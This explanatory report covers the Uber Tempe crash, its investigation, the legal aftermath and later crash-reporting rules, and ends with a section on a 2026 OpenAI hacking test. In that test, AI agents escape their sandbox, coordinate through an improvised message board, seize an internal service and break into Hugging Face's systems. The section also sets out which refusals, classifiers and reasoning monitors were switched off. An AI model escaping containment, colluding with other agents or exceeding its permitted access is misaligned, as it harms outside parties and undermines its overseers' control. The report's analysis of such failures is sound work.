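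The safety operator was streaming a television show on her phone. For 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On her first pass along the same part of Mill Avenue that night, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

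Uber banned operators from using hand-held phones while driving a test car, and posters near the operators' lounge in Tempe repeated the ban. A camera also recorded each operator. But supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber kept records only when a check found something, so it could not say how often anyone had checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found from the recordings that 18 operators had broken the phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules made using a phone at the wheel grounds for dismissal. The investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash.

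The NTSB also estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer in similar dark clothes stood on the road with a bicycle, and another officer driving towards her could see her from 637 feet (194 metres) away. On the night of the crash, the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from Herzberg, who had just entered the lane to its left. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The NTSB's estimate also allows for the chance that a driver might have seen her sooner.

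The operator's inattention therefore passes the but-for test more clearly than Uber's braking rules do, and the NTSB named it as the probable cause. But Uber had arranged the test so that almost everything depended on her attention. It had turned off Volvo's automatic braking, restricted its own, removed the second person from the car and rarely checked the in-car cameras. The NTSB thought removing the second person mattered even more because the technical decisions had already reduced the other protections. A company can easily approve each change on the assumption that the other protections are still in place. At the time, Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for operational safety, so it is not clear who was responsible for assessing the combined effect of the changes.

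### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It went back to two people per car, gave them more training and called them mission specialists. When the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

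After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber shortened the one-second pause in steps and then removed it. The car now braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the force of the impact. Uber reported that this had not increased false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph, but the cars in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph. Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. In that simulation, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at about 88 metres, and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew what the software had to detect. It had planned some of the changes before the crash, so not all of them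 are evidence of lessons learned from it.

Uber's internal audit recommended that test cars have an independent system to brake automatically when a common type of collision was imminent. The Volvos already had such a system. Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that they no longer interfered with Volvo's, and the two companies worked out when each system's braking command should take priority. From then on, Volvo's warning and automatic braking stayed active while Uber's software drove.

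Getting the two systems to work together took nine months at most, while Uber was also making many other changes. The interference was a good reason to delay the tests or run them more slowly until then, but it did not justify driving at 45 mph at night without full braking from either system.

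## Who was held responsible for the Tempe crash, 2018 to 2023

The car had recorded so much that there was little dispute about what happened in Tempe. Over the next five years, though, the authorities that handled the crash reached very different conclusions about who should be held responsible.

| Date | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Governor of Arizona | Suspended Uber's permission to test in the state |
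| 2018 | Uber and Herzberg's family | Agreed a settlement |
| March 2019 | Yavapai County Attorney | Found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part |
| November 2019 | NTSB | Named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber, Herzberg and Arizona's transport department contributing |
| September 2020 | Maricopa County prosecutors | Charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide |
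| July 2023 | Maricopa County Superior Court | Sentenced Vasquez to three years' probation for endangerment |

These bodies had different powers and standards of proof, so they were bound to disagree somewhat. But part of the disagreement came from how they divided the work, with no prosecutor or court ever weighing Uber's conduct against Vasquez's.

### The Board's order of causes

The NTSB adopted its final report on 19 November 2019. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had contributed to the crash through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate ways to deal with automation complacency. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture,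 meaning the shared values and attitudes that shape how an organisation manages safety. The NTSB listed two further factors, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Someone who read only the nineteen findings behind this statement would probably expect a different conclusion. Two are mainly about what Vasquez did, and seven criticise Uber. Even the finding that her distraction kept her from seeing Herzberg in time calls the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and the next faults Uber for failing to recognise or guard against that risk.

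The Board's case against Herzberg rested on Arizona law, which requires pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles, and on a blood test that found methamphetamine at a level the Board considered a strong sign of impairment. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. The median also had a brick pattern that looked like a path, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. The Board could not determine whether Herzberg failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake, and it called drug use only a possible explanation. Her decision to cross was a but-for cause of the crash, but it has little bearing on whether Uber ran its test responsibly, because Uber knew that people crossed there.

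Arizona appears on the list because the Board thought the state's rules were part of the problem. They required almost nothing of companies that tested with a person in the car, and Uber never had to submit an application or a safety plan. Arizona treated the crash as a problem with one company. Eight days afterward, the governor told the transport department to suspend Uber's permission to test, although Uber had already stopped. By the time the Board reported, the state had not changed its rules, so any other company could test there as Uber had.

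### Whether Uber replaced what it had removed

In Finding 7, the Board concluded that Uber removed a layer of safety redundancy and increased the risks of testing on public roads when it deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking "without replacing their full capabilities." The Board accepted that Uber had turned the equipment off in response to technical complications, but this did not affect the finding.

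This implies asking whether the developer replaced the protection it removed with one at least as good. Volvo's equipment was there to stop the car from hitting things, so the comparison has to be about that, even though Uber's software could also steer, change lanes and obey traffic lights. Here the NTSB found that Uber's software was worse in some respects. Volvo's warning would have sounded more than two seconds before Uber's alert did. Unlike Uber's software, Volvo's system would also brake hard to soften a crash it could not avoid.

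The vehicle operator could not make up for the missing automatic braking, though Uber could have argued that she did, since it had made her the main protection in emergencies. In an ordinary Volvo, both a driver and automatic braking protect pedestrians, and the operator only filled the driver's role. She was probably also a weaker protection than an ordinary driver because of automation complacency.

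A company that counts a second person in the car as part of the replacement for a safeguard has to repeat the comparison when it removes that person. In a separate finding, the Board criticised Uber for removing the second operator.

Passing the test would show only that the car protected people as well as the factory model did. The trial could still be unsafe, because experimental software can create dangers that the factory model does not have. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's system on, which the Board counted as an added layer of redundancy. Keeping the old protection while adding a new one is better where the engineering allows it, as it did here.

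The Board's statement of probable cause does not name the disabled brakes, the one-second pause or the removal of the second operator. Its closest reference to the brakes is to inadequate procedures for assessing risk. The Board seems to have chosen its words with some care. In its findings, it used "contributed" for Uber's poor oversight, failure to control complacency, safety culture and management of risk, but made the weaker claim that deactivating Volvo's equipment "increased the risks" of testing.

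The decision not to name the disabled brakes as a factor in the crash was debatable. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) would count them as a contributing factor if leaving them on would probably have prevented the crash or the death, with a threshold of 66 per cent. With the brakes on, the car missed Herzberg in 85 per cent of Volvo's simulated variants of the crash, and in the rest it hit her slowly enough to give her a much better chance of surviving. Volvo did not weight the variants by how likely they were, so the 85 per cent is not the probability that the brakes would have prevented the crash. Still, it is far enough above the threshold that an ATSB report might well have named the brakes.

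Naming the missing procedures instead makes sense because the next company to run a bad test will probably switch off something else, and a proper risk assessment might catch that too. But many people read only the probable cause, and they would not learn from it that Uber had turned off the car's equipment designed for this kind of emergency.

### A predictable crash

The Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the outcome and added a statement six days later. He argued that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and therefore not an accident, because accidents cannot be foreseen. He thought only its exact time and place were unpredictable. He noted that Uber's software was at an early stage, that Vasquez had completed the same trip 73 times without trouble, that nearly three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, and that over 70 per cent happen between intersections.

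Landsberg blamed Vasquez for using a phone when she knew the rules forbade it, and he thought Herzberg bore some responsibility for her own safety. He also thought Uber's management had shown the same automation complacency as Vasquez. Uber had decided that it no longer needed a second person in the car because the tests were going well and recording events had become easier. He also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, for issuing guidance that companies were free to ignore.

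The point about management is persuasive, though it is less direct in the Board's formal findings. Both Vasquez and the managers seem to have treated a long run without a serious crash as evidence that they could relax. The managers were in a better position to know otherwise, because they had records of earlier trips and crashes and months to reconsider, while Vasquez had a few seconds, though using those seconds well was most of her job.

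If the crash was as predictable as Landsberg thought, that would seem to count most heavily against whoever could have predicted it earliest. Yet he joined the other members in naming Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. These positions are consistent if "probable cause" means the last failure that, if avoided, would have been enough to prevent the crash. They are harder to reconcile if the phrase identifies who was most responsible, as many readers will assume.

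### Why prosecutors never charged Uber

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, would normally have handled the case. They had a conflict of interest because they had previously worked with Uber, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) linked the conflict to a public safety campaign. They passed the case to Yavapai County, whose attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, agreed to decide only whether to bring charges.

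In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that after a very thorough review there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, so we cannot tell whether she thought that Uber had behaved acceptably, that it had behaved badly but not criminally, or that the evidence would not have persuaded a jury.

Prosecutors may have decided not to charge Uber because it had broken no specific rule. No federal standard required the equipment it switched off, and Arizona did not require it to explain how it would keep its tests safe. But Vasquez had broken Uber's ban on using a phone, and Arizona forbids people to watch video while driving, though it is arguable whether someone supervising an automated car is driving it. Prosecutors can more easily show that conduct was criminal when a clear rule forbids it. If this was their reasoning, the weakness of the state's rules, which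 the Board later named as a factor in the crash, also helped protect the company from prosecution. The prosecutors gave no reasons, so this is a guess, and other developers can learn little from the decision.

Polk thought that the video of the collision probably did not show accurately what had happened, and she recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when. This was sensible, because the video alone would support the claim that no driver could have reacted in time. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested.

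Once Polk had cleared Uber, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, so she returned the case, and prosecutors there had only the individual left to consider. Polk made her decision more than eight months before the Board published its findings about Uber's safety culture, its unwatched recordings and its missing safety plan. She may have seen much of the same evidence, since she had the police file, but she did not have the Board's analysis of it.

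Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), and did so quickly, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Settlements spare families years of litigation, but they also mean that no judge or jury has to decide the case. Even a trial might not have determined whether Uber itself was at fault. An employer is usually liable for its employee's carelessness, so the family could probably have won by proving that Vasquez was careless, without showing that Uber had designed the test badly.

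### Vasquez's defence and sentence

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, two and a half years after the crash. The case did not go to trial. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. The offence was an undesignated felony, so the court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

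The parties never agreed on what Vasquez had been looking at. She told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". She told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events. According to the tablet's records, she did not touch it in the 19 minutes before the crash. By 2023, according to NHPR, her lawyers were saying that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, on her right knee, while the television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

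The Board's evidence against her lawyers' account is strong but indirect. Records from the video service show that her account was streaming continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., throughout the trip. The camera in the car recorded where she looked, but her phone was out of its view. Investigators found a slot below the tablet that would hold a phone at a good angle for the driver, roughly where she kept looking. A stream can run without anyone watching it, so these records do not exclude her lawyers' account. However, her two accounts of where the phones were do not match, and the Board specified the personal phone in its finding.

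Which screen the operator was looking at makes no difference to the but-for test, because her eyes were off the road either way, but it matters a good deal for blame. If she was reading messages from colleagues while alone in the test car, her employer's own communications were distracting her from the job it had given her. A trial might have established which screen it was.

At the sentencing, Albert Jaynes Morrison, one of Vasquez's lawyers, argued that Uber should share the blame because, with no second employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash* notes that the defence also cited the deactivated emergency braking. Morrison's argument closely resembles Landsberg's, although Landsberg had endorsed a report that put Vasquez first among the causes.

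The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. That description is a little unfair, because Uber had also made its lone operators responsible for noting unusual events on the tablet, and the Board found that this increased the demands on them. But Vasquez was not doing that at the time of the crash either.

Morrison asked for six months of unsupervised probation, and Judge David Garbarino imposed three years of supervised probation. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said her office considered the sentence appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors. Because Uber was not a defendant, the court could consider the company's decisions only as a reason to punish Vasquez less, and could not assign Uber any of the responsibility.

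### The nearest human

Critics think the Tempe crash is an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the moral and legal blame when it fails, even if that person had limited control over it. This protects the system and the company that built it. Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology at University College London, similarly sees the crash as a failure in how companies and governments run experiments on public roads.

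Marc Green, an expert on human perception, agrees in *Death By Uber 4* with the Board's emphasis on the inevitable loss of vigilance after so many uneventful laps, but finds it inexplicable that the Board then named the operator as the probable cause. He suggests that investigators turn too readily to ideas like automation complacency, which attribute the fault to a person's mental state. On his website, Visual Expert, he argues that the Board's conclusion contradicts its own analysis and matches the conclusion of the Tempe police, whose report he says ignored the evidence that people supervising automated cars perform much worse than ordinary drivers.

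The records from the car weaken this criticism. Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down, which comes to more than ten minutes. The NTSB counted 23 glances towards the bottom of the console in just under three minutes before the crash. Seven lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. This does not look like someone trying and failing to pay attention. The Board also found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

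Elish's idea fits best when the person blamed could have done little to prevent the accident. It fits the Chernobyl operators better than Vasquez, since nobody had told them their emergency button could speed up the reaction. But Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel, had trained on a closed course with dummies that stepped into the road, and could have stopped the car by braking.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It classifies Uber's car as Level 3 on the industry's six-level scale of automation, though the NTSB described the system as intended for Level 4, at which the car needs no human help within its permitted area. In a Level 3 car, the person may stop watching the road but must take over when the system alerts them. If that had been Vasquez's role, she would have a strong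 defence, because the car alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. But Uber's operators had to watch the road the whole time, with their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, so her job did not depend on reacting instantly to an alarm.

Green's claim that the Board contradicted itself is too strong, because an operator could be at fault for not watching even though it was predictable that some operator would stop. There is a tension in the Board's report, where it called one of Vasquez's long glances a clear example of deliberate distraction and elsewhere called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. But bored people often deliberately do things they would not have done if they had been busy.

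The critics have a stronger case when they question the standard the Board compared Vasquez with. The Board found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash, but that finding describes someone doing the job as Uber had written it down. Judging the design of the test requires knowing how an ordinary operator would behave when alone at night on the seventy-fourth lap. The Board itself wrote that research consistently finds humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

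There is some evidence that Vasquez was not unusual. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. It had caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, even though it rarely checked. But it kept no record of the checks that found nothing, so nobody can work out what proportion of operators used their phones, which Uber could have found out at any time by watching its own recordings. If it was one in a hundred, Vasquez was an exception and most of the blame for her conduct is hers, but if it was one in three, Uber was running a test whose main safeguard was often absent.

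## Reporting crashes of automated cars, 2018 to 2026

Before the Tempe crash, neither federal nor Arizona rules required Uber to explain how it would protect the public during its tests. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), encouraged developers to publish a safety self-assessment but did not require one or evaluate those it received. Sixteen manufacturers had published one by November 2019, according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said some assessments gave a good amount of detail while others read "like marketing brochures".

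### Six recommendations

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, but it tracks the responses. It set out most of its recommendations from the Tempe investigation in letters sent in December 2019 (NTSB, 2019). The statuses below come from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a web page updated in April 2026, and its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

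| Number | Addressed to | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments and decide whether the safeguards are appropriate, including the monitoring of operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
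| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do the same | Closed December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber's self-driving division | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

The Board can close a recommendation because the recipient carried it out, refused, or no longer exists in the same form, so a closing date alone does not prove that it was carried out. Uber expanded its voluntary assessment in August 2020 (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*) and later sold its self-driving division to another developer, Aurora. The four open recommendations are the ones addressed to governments, which could have forced every developer to comply.

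In its reply, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to transparency. It asked the Board to mark its response as acceptable, but the Board did not. NHTSA's argument is a fair reason not to grade the assessments but a weaker reason not to require them, though a compulsory report that nobody grades might only produce more promotional material. The Board repeated its request in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). NHTSA later proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, but the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that the agency has withdrawn it.

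### How the federal crash order works

In June 2021 NHTSA chose to collect information after crashes instead. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on an existing power to demand reports, so the agency needed no new law. It sent the order to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. It has amended the order three times, and the current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

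The order binds only the companies NHTSA names in it, 106 of them in May 2026. They include manufacturers of vehicles, equipment and software, and companies that operate automated cars. The order covers prototypes and test cars with a vehicle operator on board.

A company must report certain crashes on public roads if its system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window covers cases where the software hands control back just before a crash. The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving at least some of the time, from Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching. A car can count as "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for example if its braking contributed to a collision between two other vehicles.

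The deadline for reporting a crash starts when the company learns of it, even if only from an unverified news story, customer complaint or lawsuit. Companies must report a crash within five days if it causes a death, hospital treatment or an air bag deployment, or if a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For cars with an automated driving system, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of these cars by the middle of the following month.

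The company files an online form identifying the vehicle and the type of automation in use. It must also describe the road, the severity of any injuries, the damage and the car's movement before the crash, state whether recorded data exist, and write a narrative of what happened. It can claim confidentiality only for the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for), and the narrative. NHTSA publishes the rest, apart from personal information. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

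### Loosening the order in 2025

NHTSA kept the order after the administration changed in 2025 but reduced what companies had to report. Some people had expected the agency to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) compares the old and new rules.

| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
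|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a vulnerable road user involved (now: struck) | One day, with an update within ten | Five days, with updates when specified facts change |
| Air bag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away | Five days | Five days, automated driving systems only |
| Any other crash of a car with an automated driving system | Following month | Following month, if damage exceeds $1,000 or the car was alone or struck something |
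| Nothing to report | Monthly confirmation | No report |

NHTSA's best argument is that the one-day deadline made companies keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies had also complained that rushed reports were more likely to be wrong. The financial saving is less impressive. NHTSA now puts the total work at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. At the agency's figure of about $126 an hour for average labour cost, the difference is roughly $1.5 million a year, or some $14,000 for each reporting company. Part of that difference comes from better estimates rather than lighter rules.

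The main objection was to the new threshold for minor crashes. In *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), state officials argued that low-damage crashes can reveal faults in how a system detects and responds to hazards, even when another driver is to blame. But they overstated the change by writing that companies had to report a minor crash only if the damage exceeded $1,000 *and* the automated car was alone or did the striking. Under the order, either condition is enough, so companies can leave out only crashes that cause $1,000 or less in damage and in which another vehicle hit the automated car.

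Those crashes still matter for tests with reduced safeguards. Other vehicles often rear-ended Uber's test cars before Tempe, and Uber limited its software's braking because it worried about false alarms. Under the 2025 rule, a regulator might never hear about a series of minor rear-end collisions that could lead another developer to limit braking too.

NHTSA responded in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that reports of minor damage had been less useful to its investigations, and that companies must still report the more serious crashes of this type. It also rejected requests to collect reports of near misses, because of the extra work, and to require independent verification of reports, because this would delay them. The objection to verification has some force, since the order is meant to capture allegations while the evidence is fresh. But NHTSA can only follow up on a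 pattern it has some reason to suspect, and near misses would be the easiest way to find such reasons.

The objectors still wanted the order to continue. AAMVA called it the only mechanism of its kind in operation, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential. The current version runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation.

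### What the counts can show

In June 2022 NHTSA published about the first ten months of data. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them from Tesla, and 130 involving automated driving systems, 62 of them from Waymo. By 2026 the agency expected about 3,700 initial reports a year for Level 2 systems and 5,400 for automated driving systems. It credits the Level 2 reports with informing numerous investigations, and the order has revealed crashes that earlier rules would have missed. Under those rules, manufacturers reported a death only if someone else claimed that a defect was involved, and did so quarterly without identifying the automation.

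The totals are a poor guide to which company is safer, because the companies do not report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive. A developer with 20 crashes over 10 million miles would report four times as many crashes as one with 5 over 500,000 miles, but its crash rate would be a fifth of the other's.

The counts also depend on what a company can find out. Tesla's cars send data back to the company, so it learns of many crashes that another manufacturer would hear about only from a customer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that for this reason the figures may not represent all crashes. The NTSB found an example when it investigated two 2024 crashes in which Ford cars using the company's BlueCruise system struck stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Ford had no way to learn that such crashes had happened. In 2026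 the Board recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of crashes automatically.

This is less of a problem with test cars, because developers monitor their fleets closely and the cars record a lot of data. But the developer usually holds the best evidence and also writes the account.

### California's reports

California has required permits for testing automated cars since 2014. In December 2016, Uber put its cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

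A company with a California test permit must report within ten days any collision that causes injury or any amount of property damage. Every year it must also report its mileage and its disengagements, meaning the occasions when the software failed or the test driver took over for safety. The mileage makes it possible to calculate a rate, which the federal data do not allow. But a disengagement rate depends partly on how attentive the driver is. A driver looking at a phone seldom takes over, which makes the software look better. Companies may also differ in how they decide which takeovers were necessary.

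In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that would collect more information on system failures and on cars that get stuck in traffic. Since July 2026 a separate state law has let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to fine. These measures may conflict with federal policy, as NHTSA wants its own requirements to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws.

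### What Cruise left out

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

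Cruise met regulators the next day. The Department of Motor Vehicles later said that it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that employees had meant to let regulators learn what happened from the video, but that a poor internet connection had disrupted it in some meetings. The firm also found that nobody had pointed out the dragging, though more than 100 employees already knew about it.

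A bad connection might excuse the meetings, but Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order left out the dragging too.

| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order with a $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting |
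| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors in San Francisco | $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

Cruise admitted in its agreement with prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions.

The payments come to about $2.1 million, and NHTSA's share is about one per cent of the current maximum penalty under the order. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped its driverless cars across the country within days, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Only California could act so quickly, because only California had required a permit that it could suspend.

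Federal authorities penalised Cruise for omissions in its crash reports, but prosecutors never charged Uber over a death in which its own decisions about the test had played a larger part. Proving that a report omitted a known fact is much easier than proving that a company designed a test badly, and the reporting order gave prosecutors a specific document to check. This probably makes companies more careful about what they write, but it may do less to change how they test.

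The Cruise case also weakens one of NHTSA's arguments for dropping the one-day report. The agency said most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash. Cruise did so within a day, but the important fact was still missing.

### Whether a developer must say what was off

If the Tempe crash happened today, Uber would have five days to report that its software was driving and that a pedestrian had died. The categories NHTSA lists for its published data do not include which of the car's other protections were disabled. Uber could mention in the narrative that it had disabled Volvo's automatic braking, but it could also ask NHTSA to keep that passage confidential. If NHTSA agreed, other developers, state officials and the public would not see it. In California, companies reporting a collision must state whether the car was in autonomous mode and describe what happened, but they do not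 have to list disabled equipment. Neither report covers a company's decision to remove the second person from the car.

The Board's 2019 recommendations come closer, since they would have had someone examine the safeguards before a test began, but they do not explicitly ask for a list of what the developer has turned off. Such a list would largely avoid NHTSA's 2020 objection, because a regulator can record that a factory-fitted brake is disabled even if there is no agreement on how to grade a safety plan.

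The list would have limits. A car built from scratch as a robotaxi has no factory protections to compare it with. In Tempe, the list would have included Volvo's automatic braking but perhaps not the one-second pause in Uber's own software, which Uber could have described as a design choice. The list would not have helped in the Cruise crash, because pulling over after a collision was a safeguard that the software carried out at the wrong moment.

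The Board again addressed disabled automatic braking in its 2026 investigation of the Ford crashes. It found that Ford let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was steering, CBT News reported. The Board asked Ford to keep the braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and asked NHTSA to require recorders that log whether such features were available or had failed. Those records would show after a crash whether a protection was on. But the recorder recommendation covers new passenger cars with Level 2 systems, so it would not apply to a developer's prototype of a fully automated car.

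## OpenAI's test and the Hugging Face breach, May to August 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and OpenAI did not learn that they had done so until 20 July. OpenAI held much of the evidence about what went wrong.

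*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary of a timeline that Hugging Face published in late July. According to that summary, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, which seem to have been connected with hacking tests. The agents also copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and obtained credentials for its internal systems, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

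### What OpenAI turned off and what it kept

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, later examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

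In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests and had run the test without its production classifiers. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, and it uses such results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. This is a fair reason, but it applies better to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the research model, which OpenAI says it never intended to release. The company may still need to know how dangerous its internal models are, and it says it tests both internal models and models intended for release.

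The agents also lacked protections that have less to do with measurement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published alongside the company's technical report, explains that customers' agents work under standing instructions, and that a second model can review risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI also had monitors that looked for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. These monitors covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most use of its internal coding agents, but not the hacking test.

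OpenAI had a good reason to leave off the classifiers that block hacking, because they would have made the test impossible. That reason does not apply to the monitors, which read the agents' reasoning and alert a person, because they would hardly have changed the scores.

OpenAI relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct access to the internet. It could install software only through a service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents from contacting one another. The company's ordinary security tools monitored the research environment as well. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox beforehand.

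In the test, OpenAI also let some agents use far more computing power for reasoning than its products allow, and many of the agents ran for several days.

### The warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop before the breach, and one more to notice it afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
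| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known route |
| 7 July | The fixes were in place | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by unknown AI agents the day before | Asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
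| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Began shutting down the test |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in the Hugging Face attack | Told Hugging Face, and informed the public the next day |

The trouble started during training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents in the internal software service. Other agents found such notes and began to add their own, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet.

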